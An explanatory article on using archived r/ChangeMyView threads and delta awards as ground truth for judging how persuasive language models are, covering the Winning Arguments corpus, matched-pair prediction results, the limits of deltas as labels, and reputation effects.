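# Archived ChangeMyView threads and delta awards as ground truth for AI persuasiveness

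## How ChangeMyView works and why its archive is used to test AI

ChangeMyView (CMV) is a forum on the discussion site Reddit where people post an opinion they hold and invite strangers to argue them out of it. When a reply changes someone's view, that person marks it with a delta (Δ), the symbol mathematicians use for change. The threads and deltas stay online, and researchers have studied them for a decade to find out what makes an argument work. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now also use the threads to test how persuasive their models are. In these tests, called archival evaluations, they give a model a stored post, have it write a rebuttal, and compare the result with what people wrote at the time. They post nothing to the forum and don't contact the original poster (OP).

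ChangeMyView opened in January 2013. Its founder, Kal Turnbull, was a Scottish high-school student, according to Boing Boing's *Reddit's wonderful "Change My View" forum launches its own independent website* (2019). *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016), whose collection of threads many later studies use, reports about 211,000 subscribers. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) reports over 3 million by March 2023.

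### The rules for posters and repliers

*ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) reproduces the forum's submission rules, which require posters to hold the view they post and be open to changing it. The title must begin with "CMV:" and sum up the view. The body must explain the reasoning behind the view in at least 500 characters, and the poster must be willing to talk with people who reply, starting within three hours. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* lists the same 500-character minimum and three-hour limit five years later, so these requirements seem to have held steady. They also explain much of the forum's appeal for testing a model, because an archived post includes reasons to respond to and its writer was around to read the replies.

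*Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the forum's users, lists the rules for repliers in full. Rule 1 requires a root reply, meaning one made directly to the post, to challenge at least one aspect of the stated view, "however minor", or ask a clarifying question. Rule 2 bans rudeness, and Rule 3 bans accusing anyone of bad faith or of being unwilling to change their view. Rule 4 governs deltas. Rule 5 asks for a meaningful contribution, so moderators remove comments that consist only of a link, a joke or an expression of agreement. Because of these rules, most archived root replies are attempts at rebuttal, which evaluators can compare with AI replies. Rule 1 also allows clarifying questions, though, and these are a poor comparison for an AI reply that argues a case.

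Volunteer moderators enforce these rules by hand. They removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018, according to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019), and temporarily banned users after a third removal within six months. Koshy and colleagues surveyed 798 users and found that more than 70% supported four of the five rules. But when the same users judged specific comments that had been reported, their opinions matched the moderators' decisions only loosely, with correlations between .14 and .45 depending on the rule. Many members would therefore have made different choices about which replies to keep on the forum. Tan and colleagues also note that some of the rules were added after the forum opened, so replies from different periods were not all moderated under the same rules.

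### The delta and DeltaBot

To award a delta, a user replies to the comment that persuaded them, types "!delta" or the delta symbol, and explains what changed. Rule 4, in the version Koshy and colleagues print, requires anyone who has acknowledged a change of view to award a delta and include the explanation "so we know it's genuine". It forbids deltas for any other purpose, including sarcasm, jokes and what the moderators call "super-upvote" deltas. The moderators' example of a violation is a user who gave someone a delta for at least understanding why the user felt that way.

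An automated account called DeltaBot monitors the forum for deltas, confirms them in the thread and keeps a leaderboard of the users with the most, as *Change My Frame* (2024) describes. Each user's total also appears beside their username. A forum moderator, commenting in 2015 on Econlib's blog post *change my view* (2015), explained that DeltaBot refused any delta that another user gave to the OP, and any whose explanation was shorter than a minimum the moderator remembered as about 200 characters. The moderator also said that the bot had been broken for a few weeks and that a colleague was running a substitute program to track awards. An old blog comment is weak evidence, but it is a reason to interpret a missing delta carefully, since it may reflect a short explanation or a faulty bot as well as a reader who wasn't persuaded.

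*Venire* (2024), a paper about a tool for forum moderators, reproduces a complete exchange. The post, titled "CMV:Taylor Swift is an average musician", concedes that Swift can hold a tune and play instruments while singing, but ranks her well below Beyoncé as a performer and complains that all her songs are about breakups. One reply points to her workload, citing a year of three-and-a-half-hour shows, eleven studio albums, and new music written on tour. It adds that she supports other artists and invites fans to events. The OP says that someone else had already made the point about her personality, agrees that she avoids drama and helps smaller artists, and ends with "!delta". The record shows only that this reply won a delta, although the change was narrow and the OP credits another commenter with part of the idea. The OP still does not much like the music and ignores the material about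 workload that fills most of the reply.

ChangeMyView's own explanation, quoted by The Next Web (2019), tells users to reply with a delta to a comment that changed their view, whether or not they wrote the original post. Tan and colleagues counted only the deltas that OPs gave, which makes sense because the OP is the only participant whose starting view and reasons are on the page. An OP can give several deltas. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) cites a post arguing that the law should not treat massive companies and local businesses the same. The OP gave deltas to three replies: one doubted whether anyone could define "large" and "small", another said the law already distinguished them, and a third warned that the proposal would hurt the people it was meant to help. In that paper's collection of 100,170 posts and 5.8 million replies, about 1% of replies had a delta.

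Researchers who turn DeltaBot's record into data must also decide which comments to credit, since an OP often gives the delta several messages into a conversation. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) counts every earlier comment by the winner in that thread as opinion-changing, so a throwaway opening remark can be labeled persuasive because a later comment succeeded. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) keeps only root replies that won a delta directly. Each label then reflects a single argument, but the data leaves out every view that changed through conversation.

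### Why the delta looked like ground truth

Ground truth is the reading that an evaluator accepts as correct and checks all other readings against. A rain forecast, for example, can be checked against a rain gauge the next morning. Many judgements about text have no comparable check. *Venire* includes the moderation of rude comments among these, since a program that predicts whether a comment breaks the rule is right only to the extent that it anticipates what different moderators prefer.

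It is easier to establish whether a reply changed the mind of the person it addressed than how persuasive it was, because that person can answer the first question. The delta is attractive as a measure because a CMV rule requires them to answer in public and give reasons. Chen and colleagues call the delta "the ground truth" without qualification when they grade language models. But it is ground truth about only one reader, and a reply that failed to persuade the OP may have persuaded many others who never commented.

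Upvotes, which any Reddit reader can give to show approval, are far more plentiful than deltas but much less informative. A reader who agreed with a reply before opening the thread can upvote it, and the vote doesn't record what they believed before or after reading. The forum's moderators evidently saw the difference, since they consider it abuse to use a delta as a stronger kind of upvote.

The other possible label is the opinion of an outsider who reads the exchange and judges whether it is persuasive. Musi and colleagues used both kinds of label to study concessions, in which a writer grants an opponent's point before disagreeing. Writers on rhetoric have thought concessions persuasive since antiquity. On CMV, they were almost equally common in replies that won a delta and replies that did not. But when the researchers ran their concession-detecting program on Yahoo News comments that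 crowdworkers had labelled as persuasive or not, concessions were more common in the persuasive ones. This suggests that onlookers credited a device that made little difference to the people in the argument. The evidence is weak, because the comments came from different sites and the program was not very accurate (its F1 score was 46%, where 100% is perfect). Still, it gives some reason to worry that outsiders report what sounds persuasive rather than what changes minds.

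Tan and colleagues list two further advantages. A delta identifies the individual argument that changed someone's view, while other debate sites might show at most that the view had changed. Several people also respond to the same person's stated reasons, so a researcher can compare a reply that worked with one that failed while holding the person and the topic fixed. Tan and colleagues knew of no other debate site that combined these features. Boing Boing reported that by 2019 Google's sister company Jigsaw had used the forum's data to train tools that rank comments.

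### An archival evaluation in four steps

The procedure is simple enough to write on a card.

1. Take a stored post from the forum.
2. Have a language model write a reply to it.
3. Choose human replies for comparison. These are the human baseline.
4. Score the AI replies and the human replies.

Dönmez and Falenska started with 20,626 ChangeMyView posts that predate 2016, so no language model wrote any of the human text, and kept 13,504 on social and political subjects. They added the line "You have one chance to change my view" to each post and collected one reply from each of three models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B-instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, all far behind current systems. Crowdworkers compared the AI replies with human comments that had won deltas, and in 83% of cases judged the AI reply more likely to change the poster's view. OpenAI also tests its models on ChangeMyView posts, but has human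 evaluators grade each reply from 1 to 5.

That 83% is striking because the losing human replies had already changed a poster's view, while the AI replies had no such record. The style of the AI replies may account for some of the result. Nearly all of them expressed trust in the poster, often by opening with "I understand your perspective", while trust was among the rarest social signals in the human comments that had changed a view. The posters might have welcomed such courtesy, or the crowdworkers might have been rewarding a tone that does little to persuade someone defending an opinion. Researchers can't tell which from the archive, because its deltas went to human replies and the AI replies were written years after the threads went quiet, too late to earn one. This is the central difficulty of the method.

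Evaluators therefore need another judge to replace the OP at the fourth step. They use third-party raters, language models, or classifiers trained on deltas. The crowdworkers above were third-party raters, people who read a stored exchange they had not taken part in.

A language model is a cheaper judge. The evaluator shows it a post and a reply and asks whether the reply would earn a delta. Chen and colleagues tested eight models this way on human replies with known outcomes. The models' agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores may also be inflated, because the archived threads are older than the models and a judge may have memorized which replies earned deltas. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) tests for this by removing identifying details from each exchange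 and asking the judge twice, once with the forum named and the delta explained, and once with neither.

In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) coded replies for ten rhetorical strategies and fitted a statistical model to the deltas to predict which replies would succeed. Conceding a point was the strongest positive predictor. This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Musi and colleagues, who identified concessions by words such as "but" and "however". Two teams using the same deltas can reach different conclusions about what earns them, depending on how they describe the text.

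For both kinds of program, the human replies are the baseline. They are also the only replies on which evaluators can check the judge, because only they have deltas. Using the judge on AI replies assumes that its accuracy on human writing carries over to AI writing, and evaluators can't test that assumption with the archived deltas.

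## The "winning arguments" corpus and its matched pairs

Researchers who need archived replies with known outcomes mostly use the collection that Tan and colleagues released with their 2016 paper, usually called the "winning arguments" corpus after the paper's title. Dönmez and Falenska, Chen and colleagues, and Freeborn and colleagues all drew on it, so the choices Tan's team made still shape much of what researchers conclude from the archive.

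### What Tan and colleagues collected

The team gathered forum discussions that began between January 2013 and the end of August 2015. They counted only deltas from OPs, so they left out posts by people who had since deleted their Reddit accounts, since they could no longer tell which comments were the OP's. That left 20,626 posts and about 1.26 million comments, which they split by date.

| | Training set | Held-out set |
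|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 January 2013 to 7 May 2015 | 8 May to 1 September 2015 |
| Posts | 18,363 | 2,263 |
| Comments | 1,114,533 | 145,733 |
| Original posters | 12,351 | 1,823 |
| Participants | 69,965 | 16,923 |
| Matched pairs | 3,456 | 807 |

Researchers look for patterns in a training set and then check them on a held-out set they have not studied. In a March 2016 blog post walking through the files, Tan explains that the team collected the held-out threads only after developing its work on the training set, so nobody could have tuned a method to them. But the forum changed over time, so a method that scores poorly on the later threads may have learned something true only of the earlier ones.

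The raw threads need cleaning before use. Dönmez and Falenska merged the two sets, since they weren't training a model, and removed deleted entries and comments of one or two words, leaving 20,151 posts and 1,193,483 comments. Edits are a more serious problem, because a poster who has changed their mind may edit the post to say so. Tan and colleagues removed marked edits and, when predicting which posters would change their view, also dropped every post containing the word "changed". An evaluator who skips this step may give a model a post that already reports the outcome.

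### The smaller edition and a later corpus

Papers that cite the winning arguments corpus don't all use the same data. A smaller edition, with 3,051 posts, 293,297 comments and 34,911 speakers, comes with ConvoKit, a software toolkit for studying conversations. Freeborn and colleagues give the same figures for their data. Each comment in this edition has a flag, which is 1 if the comment convinced the OP, 0 if it failed, and empty if the comment is there only for context.

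*The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the smaller edition as a subset of conversations from 1 January 2013 to 7 May 2015. The full release's training set covers the same dates, so the smaller edition has none of the held-out threads. Its threads have about 96 comments per post, compared with 61 in the training set. The pair task described below requires at least ten challengers per thread, so selecting threads for that task would produce this difference, but that doesn't prove ConvoKit's editors chose them that way. Either way, a success rate calculated on the smaller edition is a poor estimate of the rate on the whole forum.

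A group from Bauhaus-Universität Weimar and Leipzig University later published the *Webis ChangeMyView Corpus 2020 (Webis-CMV-20)*, which runs to September 2017. It has its own pairs of delta and non-delta comments, as well as data for predicting which posters will change their minds. It also includes forum members' posting histories, so researchers can study the people arguing as well as their arguments. The corpus description dates the forum's opening to 2005, but that is the year Reddit itself started.

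### How the pairs work

Tan and colleagues compared winning and losing replies to the same post. Comparing all the winning replies on the forum with all the losing ones would be misleading, because some posters are easily persuaded and replies to them would win whatever their quality.

For each challenger who won a delta, they took the messages that person wrote in that line of conversation, starting with the root reply. They then searched the same thread for an unsuccessful challenger whose root reply used the most similar vocabulary. Their measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined:

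J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

They ignored stopwords, common words such as "the" and "of". If the remaining words are "speed", "limit", "highway" and "accident" in one reply and "speed", "limit", "insurance" and "court" in the other, the replies share two of six distinct words, so their similarity is one third.

The team also required root replies to have at least 50 words, which removes most clarifying questions. Each thread needed at least ten challengers and at least three unsuccessful attempts made before the OP's last comment, so that the OP had probably seen those attempts.

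In one pair printed in the paper, two commenters reply to a post arguing that people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they aren't reckless. The first gives a numbered list of difficulties, asking who decides what counts as reckless, how drivers would judge when to pass, and how courts and insurers would assign blame after a crash. The second asks the OP to imagine one driver doing 35 and another who wants to do 65, and argues that speed limits keep people safe by letting them know what to expect from everyone else. The second reply won the delta, though I suspect many readers would have picked the first.

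Within a pair, neither the OP's stubbornness nor the topic's popularity can explain why one reply won and the other lost. Choosing the most similar losing reply also makes the two replies more likely to make similar points, which shifts the comparison toward phrasing. This suited Tan and colleagues, who were studying style, but it is less suitable for evaluating AI, since a model might persuade people with a better argument rather than better phrasing.

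The paired replies still differ in author, arrival time and length. One author may be a regular with dozens of deltas beside their username. Always choosing the earlier reply identified the winning one in only 54.3% of the training pairs. The team matched on vocabulary rather than length because they didn't have enough data to match on both, and their annotators found pairs matched on vocabulary easier to compare. As a check, they made a second version of each pair with the longer root reply cut to the length of the shorter one.

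The pairs also come only from threads in which someone won a delta. About 70% of threads with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the OP ended without a delta, so the pairs include no data on the people who were hardest to persuade.

Chen and colleagues instead matched each winning root reply with a randomly chosen losing one from the same thread, which gave them 3,016 pairs from 2,262 posts. Both replies in a pair still address the same poster, but their arguments are likely to differ more.

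### Timing, persistence and numbers

Before studying the language of the replies, Tan and colleagues looked at how the conversations unfolded. They limited this analysis to the busier threads and did not claim that any of the patterns were causal.

When a post drew ten or more challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. To check whether this was because regulars notice new posts sooner, the team repeated the count with people commenting on the forum for the first time, and early challengers still had the advantage. An AI reply written years later has no position in the original order of replies, which complicates any comparison with human replies.

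Challengers who went back and forth with the OP a little did better than those who wrote once and left. But among those who wrote five replies, only about one in 3,000 won a delta, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more did. Long arguments don't necessarily harden people's views, since exchanges in which the OP concedes quickly stay short.

Posts that attracted more challengers were more likely to end in a delta, with diminishing returns. This could be because a crowd is persuasive in itself or because more people bring more arguments. To separate the two explanations, *Winning Arguments* compared individual lines of conversation with the same number of replies, from two to four, since people within a line usually argue over the same point. Lines with a single challenger succeeded more often than lines with several. This is evidence against a crowd being persuasive in itself, although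 it's possible that weaker opening replies attract more challengers.

Frequent challengers won more often than occasional ones, but they don't seem to have improved with practice. The success rate of people who had tried to change at least 16 views didn't rise from their earliest attempts to their latest. They may have been better from the start, or they may have moved on to harder posts as they gained experience.

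### The wording of winning replies

The strongest clue to which reply in a pair had won was how much its vocabulary overlapped with the post's. Relative to their length, winning replies shared fewer content words and more stopwords with the post. Tan and colleagues suggest that content words missing from the post are a sign of new information or a new perspective, and that similar stopwords may mean the challenger has adapted to the poster's style.

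Their pairing method could have affected this result, since the two replies in a pair already resemble each other. But Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their randomly matched pairs. Replies with less overlap were more likely to win, with an odds ratio of 1.15, where 1 would mean no relationship. Longer replies (1.46) and replies with links (1.16) also did better. This shows that the finding holds under a different pairing method, but it isn't an independent replication because both teams used threads from the same corpus.

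Winning replies had more paragraphs, bullet points and italics, and used calmer words. Quoting the OP made no difference in root replies. Several of the other differences came from length alone. For example, hedges such as "it could be the case" were more common in winning replies, but not after the team cut both replies to the same length. Links and calm language still predicted success in the shortened pairs. Chen and colleagues controlled for length and found that definitive words such as "certainly" were associated with slightly more success.

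To test these clues together, Tan and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to choose the winner of each pair. They ran it on the held-out pairs only once, so that they couldn't adjust it after seeing the answers. A model using overlap between reply and post was right for 65.1% of root replies, compared with 59.6% for a model using only the individual words in the replies. Adding the style features to overlap made little difference.

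| Text available to the model | Length alone | Overlap with the post |
|---|---|---|
| Root reply | 60% | 65% |
| Root replies cut to equal length | 50% | about 64% |
| All the challenger's messages in that line of conversation | 66% | about 71% |

The bottom row is the least useful for judging AI replies, though its result looks the most impressive. A challenger usually writes a second and third message because the OP answered the first, so the extra text partly reflects how the OP was already reacting. A model that writes a single reply to a stored post has to be compared with root replies, where the figure is 65%.

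### Predicting which posters will change their minds

If evaluators knew which posters were open to persuasion, they could allow for the difficulty of each post. Tan and colleagues tried to predict this from the post alone. They used 10,743 training posts and 1,529 held-out posts, each with at least ten challengers and at least one reply from the original poster, so that a view wouldn't seem resistant just because few people had argued against it.

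Posters who changed their minds used "I" and "my" more, while those who didn't used "we" and "our" more. Those who changed their minds also wrote more calmly, divided their posts into more paragraphs, and chose words that express more control. They were more likely to use words such as "help" and "please", while the others were more likely to use words such as "anyone", "nothing" and "certain".

These differences are real but nearly useless for prediction. The best model had an AUC of 0.54, where AUC is the chance that the model correctly picks out the poster who changed their mind when paired with one who didn't, so 0.5 is guessing. A simplified version in Tan's walk-through scored 0.531. People did no better in a pilot study, where annotators who saw two posts and had to choose the one whose author had changed their mind were right half the time.

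Evaluators therefore can't correct for a stubborn poster by reading the post. They have to compare replies to the same post, as in the matched pairs, or average over enough posts that differences between posters even out.

### The pair task ten years later

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, by Baptiste Arnaudo, Amine Bennouna and Sébastien Martin, tested a range of methods on 800 of the 807 held-out pairs in 2026. It left out the other seven because each had a root reply shorter than 20 words or longer than 1,200.

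| Method | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, trained on 3,411 pairs | 64.88% | 61.50–68.00% |
| The 2016 features | 63.75% | 60.38–67.00% |
| 29 features discovered with a language model | 62.63% | 59.38–66.00% |
| Embeddings, trained on 400 pairs | 61.63% | 58.25–65.00% |
| Reply length alone | 59.25% | 55.88–62.75% |
| A language model asked directly | 56.94% | 54.19–59.88% |
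| Chance | 50% | |

Embeddings are long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent the meaning of a text. The predictors based on the 2016 features, reply length and the 29 discovered features were all trained on just 400 pairs. The model asked directly to choose the winning reply had no training on the pairs. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because these models tend to favor a reply based on its position.

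The 2016 features chose the right reply in 510 of the 800 pairs. Counting words got 474 right, and the language model did slightly worse than that. The intervals are wide enough that the order of the top few methods could easily change with another 800 pairs. Arnaudo and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-5.4 mini, as their judge, so its score is a poor guide to what the strongest models could do.

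The 29 discovered features include recognizable techniques, and the researchers measured how often the winning reply in each pair scored higher on each feature. It scored higher on concrete illustrations in 60.4% of pairs, on qualifying its claims in 59.6%, and on counterexamples in 58.1%. It scored higher on conceding part of the OP's point in 53.2%, with an interval that included 50%. That result is closer to Musi and colleagues' finding on concessions than to Freeborn and colleagues'. None of these percentages control for length, and a longer reply has more room for examples and qualifications.

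Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, ran five language models on all 807 held-out pairs. When shown both replies and asked which was more persuasive, the models strongly favored whichever came second, so the team had each model score the replies separately from 1 to 10. The models chose the winner in 53.8% to 56.7% of pairs without the original post and in 59.0% to 62.0% with it.

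They then had the models analyze each reply for six persuasion strategies, such as attacking someone's reputation or oversimplifying, and trained a small neural network on the resulting scores. OpenAI's o3 gave the best result, 64.5%. Averaging its scores without training gave 60.6%, so learning how this forum's posters respond added about four points.

### Why the scores stop near 65%

Tan and colleagues got 65.1% in 2016 with word overlap, and two teams using far more powerful tools in 2026 got 64.5% and 64.9%. These three results suggest a ceiling but are too few to establish one, and other researchers may have trained better models on these pairs between 2016 and 2026. More data might also help, since the embeddings gained more than three percentage points when Arnaudo and colleagues trained them on 3,411 pairs instead of 400.

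If there is a ceiling, it is probably partly because the replies don't contain enough information. Whether someone finds a reply convincing also depends on what they already know, which other replies they've read, and perhaps how much time they have. The results from Labruna and colleagues suggest this, since every model did better when given the OP's post. But a post of a few hundred words still covers very little of what its author thinks.

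The labels may also be to blame. A losing reply may have been just as persuasive as the winner if the OP credited only the one they read first. Chen and colleagues point out that the errors in their own data are lopsided, since a root reply can count as a failure even though it started a conversation that later changed the OP's mind.

If one pair in five were labeled with an arbitrary winner, a perfect judge would get half of those right by luck and score 90% overall. A method that scores 65% would be getting about 69% of the other pairs right, so that much noise barely changes the estimate of its accuracy. For noise alone to hold a perfect judge to 65%, seven pairs in ten would need an arbitrary winner. That seems like a lot, but researchers can't rule it out from the archive, because they would have to ask posters about the replies they passed over.

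A program that predicts deltas from text gets about one pair in three wrong. Averaging over thousands of replies would cancel out random mistakes but not a consistent bias. Length alone accounts for more than 9 of the 15 points by which the best method in the 2026 comparison beat chance, so a program trained on these pairs has likely learned that longer replies win. If the evaluator let a language model write twice as much as the human challengers, the model could score well without being any more persuasive.

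## What a delta records and what it leaves out

Some of the difficulty in predicting deltas comes from the delta itself, which is a crude measurement. An OP either awards one or doesn't, so someone who abandons a position altogether and someone who gives up a single example both count as one success. Freeborn and colleagues separate three outcomes. In a full reversal, the OP gives up the original view. In a modification, the OP revises or qualifies it. In a concession, the OP grants that the other side has a good point without fully changing their mind. (These concessions come from the OP, while the ones Musi and colleagues studied come from the people replying.)

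*Attitude Change on Reddit's Change My View* (Priniski and Horne, 2018) quotes a reply to a post arguing that unpaid internships should be illegal. The reply admits that such internships shut out talented people who can't go a few months without pay, but defends them as important to any developed economy. The OP might have answered with a reversal ("I was wrong, and a ban would do more harm than good"), a modification ("I'd now ban them only at profitable companies"), or a concession ("You're right that some small charities depend on them, but I'd still ban them"). The archive would record any of these answers as a 1 if it came with a delta and a long enough explanation.

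The forum deliberately accepts partial changes, and Priniski and Horne describe the delta as an award from anyone who has "even partially" changed their mind. If a post gives three reasons and a reply undermines one, the delta may refer to that reason alone. Concessions are borderline, since the moderators forbid giving a delta for merely understanding the other side. *Attentive Interaction Model* (Jo, Poddar and colleagues, 2018) presents a program designed around partial change. The program looks for the parts of the OP's reasoning that seem open to change, then examines how a reply bears on them.

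Freeborn and colleagues had only a yes-or-no flag for deltas in their data, so they couldn't say how often a delta meant a reversed view and how often it meant a concession on a minor point. An evaluator who predicts that an AI reply would earn a delta therefore can't say which of the two it would have produced.

### Changes that the archive misses

Even the three categories don't measure how far someone moved. Suppose posters could rate their confidence in a view from 0 to 100. One goes from 55 to 45 and announces a reversal. Another moves three times as far, from 95 to 65, but still holds the view and says they have modified it. A third drops from 95 to 80 and never comes back to the thread, so every reply they received counts as a failure. ChangeMyView asks posters for their view and their reasons, but not for their confidence, so researchers have no starting figure to compare with a later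 one.

Priniski and Horne suggest that some users may not award a delta even when they have changed their minds, and propose surveying them. Freeborn and colleagues expect deltas to miss partial, private and delayed changes, so they treat their findings as conservative about how often persuasion happens. That is reasonable for unrecorded changes, but deltas awarded for token concessions inflate the count, and nobody knows which error is larger.

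The apparent rate of persuasion also depends on whether researchers count comments or posts. *The language of opinion change on social media* (Monti, Aiello and colleagues, 2022) covers 46,046 posts on social and political subjects. About 1% of the 3.7 million comments won a delta, but 44% of the posts had at least one winning comment. An evaluator could quote either figure as the human success rate.

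The datasets mostly miss bystanders. Readers who never comment don't appear in any of them, and Tan and colleagues left out deltas from anyone but the original poster. Priniski and Horne instead searched 500 of the forum's top threads for the delta symbol or "!delta", regardless of who typed it. This picks up some bystanders, but it may also pick up comments that merely mention deltas or that DeltaBot rejected.

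It is even harder to find out how long a change lasts. *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues, 2023) approached the question indirectly by looking at what posters did elsewhere on the site. It compared 13,871 users who had given a delta with 15,026 who had posted without giving one, and checked which of 51 social and political forums each had joined or left within a year. Overall, the delta group was no more likely to switch forums. The groups did differ on seven forums, most of them satirical or built around memes. For example, users who had given a delta were roughly 20% more likely to leave The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters.

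Posting on CMV at all was associated with more switching than posting on AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum (odds ratio 1.51), and this difference was larger than the one associated with giving a delta. This is weak evidence that deltas mark short-lived changes, because a person can change their mind about a tax and keep reading the same forums. But it means researchers have little independent confirmation that a delta marks a lasting change.

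### Which comment gets the credit

When a delta comes late in a conversation, researchers have to decide which comments earned it. In an invented thread under the internship post, Ana writes a root reply and the OP objects. She answers with figures on who takes unpaid placements, the OP objects again, and her third message wins the thread's first delta. Ben has meanwhile posted a root reply making much the same point, which the OP reads but doesn't answer. Five studies would each treat this delta differently.

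| Study | What it counts as successful | In this thread |
|---|---|---|
| Dönmez and Falenska | Every comment by the winner above the delta | All three of Ana's messages |
| Monti and colleagues | The comment that received the delta | Ana's third message |
| Chen and colleagues | Root replies that received a delta directly | Nothing |
| Priniski and Horne | The whole line of conversation leading to the delta | Ana's messages and the OP's objections |
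| *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* | The challenger who won the discussion's first delta | Ana |

Dönmez and Falenska chose their rule because an OP may award a delta several messages after the one that mattered. Their rule is unlikely to miss that message, whereas Chen and colleagues' rule would discard Ana's success.

The choice greatly affects the data. Dönmez and Falenska took 7,254 successful comments on social and political posts alone, while Chen and colleagues took 3,016 on posts of every kind from the same corpus.

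The stricter rule suits tests of a model that writes a single reply better, because Ana's opening message didn't persuade the OP, and her third may make little sense to someone who hasn't read the first two. Including such comments in the human baseline probably makes it easier to beat, which may account for part of the AI replies' lead in Dönmez and Falenska's comparison. The stricter rule may not leave out many changes of view, since Priniski and Horne found that most exchanges that ended in a delta were only one reply deep. They sampled popular threads, though, and quieter ones may differ.

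Ben gets no credit under any of the five rules, even if his reply had already half-convinced the OP. *In Opinion Holders' Shoes* (Guo, Zhang and Singh, 2020) criticizes earlier research for neglecting the cumulative influence of comments by several people, and instead predicts the point in a discussion at which the OP's view changes. This is more realistic, and it fits the Taylor Swift thread described earlier, where the OP said that someone else had already made the point. But it makes individual replies hard to score, because a delta may reward the last of several comments that together changed a view.

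### Reputation

The delta total beside Ana's name may also have helped her, although regulars may win more often simply because they argue better. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* compares users on the all-time leaderboard with equally active users who persuaded fewer people. The top persuaders were more likely to cite outside evidence and use moral reasoning, wrote longer comments, and argued back and forth more. Because users with high totals also write differently, comparing success rates can't separate the effect of the total from the effect of the writing.

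*Influence via Ethos*, by Emaad Manzoor and three other researchers, tried to separate the effect of reputation from that of skill, using more than a million debates over seven years. It used neural language models to control for the text of the arguments, and the order of replies to find differences in reputation unrelated to skill. Early replies have an advantage, so someone whose past replies mostly arrived late will have fewer deltas than an equally good arguer who replied early. Using only these differences, the paper estimated that ten more deltas raise the probability of success by 31% relative to the forum's average (for example, from 2% to about 2.6%). The estimate depends on early arrival having no other link to later success, but people who habitually reply early may differ from others in ways that also help them persuade.

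Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022), in *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, avoided that problem by running an experiment on the live forum. From late December 2020 to early March 2021, with the moderators' agreement, they hid the delta totals of a randomly chosen half of 19,965 users who had at least one delta. DeltaBot restored a user's total after each new delta, so the team ran a program every minute to hide it again. They then compared the two groups' persuasion rates. A user's persuasion rate is the share of posts they challenged on which they won a delta.

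| Deltas before the experiment | Users | Effect of hiding the total on the persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 18,892 | No detectable change |
| 10–39 | 844 | Up 1.2 percentage points (84%) |
| 40 or more | 229 | Down 2.3 percentage points (41%) |

Showing a user's delta total seems to have made them less persuasive if the total was middling and more persuasive if it was high. Hiding a high total cut the persuasion rate from just under 6% to just over 3%. Among users with at least 100 deltas, the drop was larger for those who wrote the longest replies. Manzoor and colleagues think this suggests that posters rely on reputation when there is a lot to read, but only 72 users had that many deltas.

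These effects may be smaller than they look. The researchers chose the three groups after seeing results for seven narrower ones, and the effect for the high-status group was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). Hiding totals had no detectable effect across all users, which is hard to reconcile with the 31% estimate. Part of the explanation may be that the experiment weighted users equally, and 95% of them had fewer than ten deltas. The 229 people with 40 or more made up about 1% of users but accounted for 26% of the posts challenged, so reputation could matter a good deal in the archive even if it hardly affects the typical user.

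Archival evaluations usually remove the author's delta total from a human reply before a rater or program judges it, and AI replies never had one. This makes the comparison between texts fairer, but it means that some replies used to check the judge earned their deltas partly because of information the judge can't see.

### Courtesy, politics and appearing open-minded

Monti and colleagues studied which social purposes successful comments serve, to test the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that people reach agreement through shared knowledge, mutual trust and accord with one another. They used a program trained on about 9,000 hand-labelled sentences to score each sentence of a comment for nine purposes, including conveying knowledge, giving support and expressing conflict. A comment's score for each purpose was that of its highest-scoring sentence.

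Comments that won a delta had 119% higher odds than other comments of conveying knowledge, 80% higher odds of pointing out a similarity, and 65% higher odds of expressing trust. Comments that served none of the purposes studied were about 77% less likely to win. These associations held after accounting for comment length and how positive or negative the wording was.

Conveying knowledge is close to what most people mean by argument. One of the paper's examples is a commenter explaining that Britain's National Health Service isn't free, because people pay for it through tax. Pointing out a similarity, as in "I'm glad to know we agree on this", gives the OP no reason to change their mind, although it may make them more willing to listen. Freeborn and colleagues similarly found that replies were more likely to succeed if they showed empathy and less likely to if they challenged the OP's assumptions.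 But Monti and colleagues found that praise and gratitude went with slightly fewer deltas, probably because people who praise a post tend to agree with it.

The odds of a delta were also about 71% lower when the commenter and the OP had both posted in the same partisan forum. Political allies may have less to disagree about, so this needn't be prejudice. Together, though, all these factors explain very little. The best-fitting of the main models had an adjusted pseudo-R² of 0.023, where 0 means that the variables don't help at all.

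Monti and colleagues interpret their results causally, which requires assuming that a user's profile has a negligible influence. They assume this because judging people by anything other than their arguments goes against the spirit of the forum. But the experiment by Manzoor and colleagues suggests that posters do it anyway, and Monti and colleagues themselves list the author's reputation among the influences on a debate.

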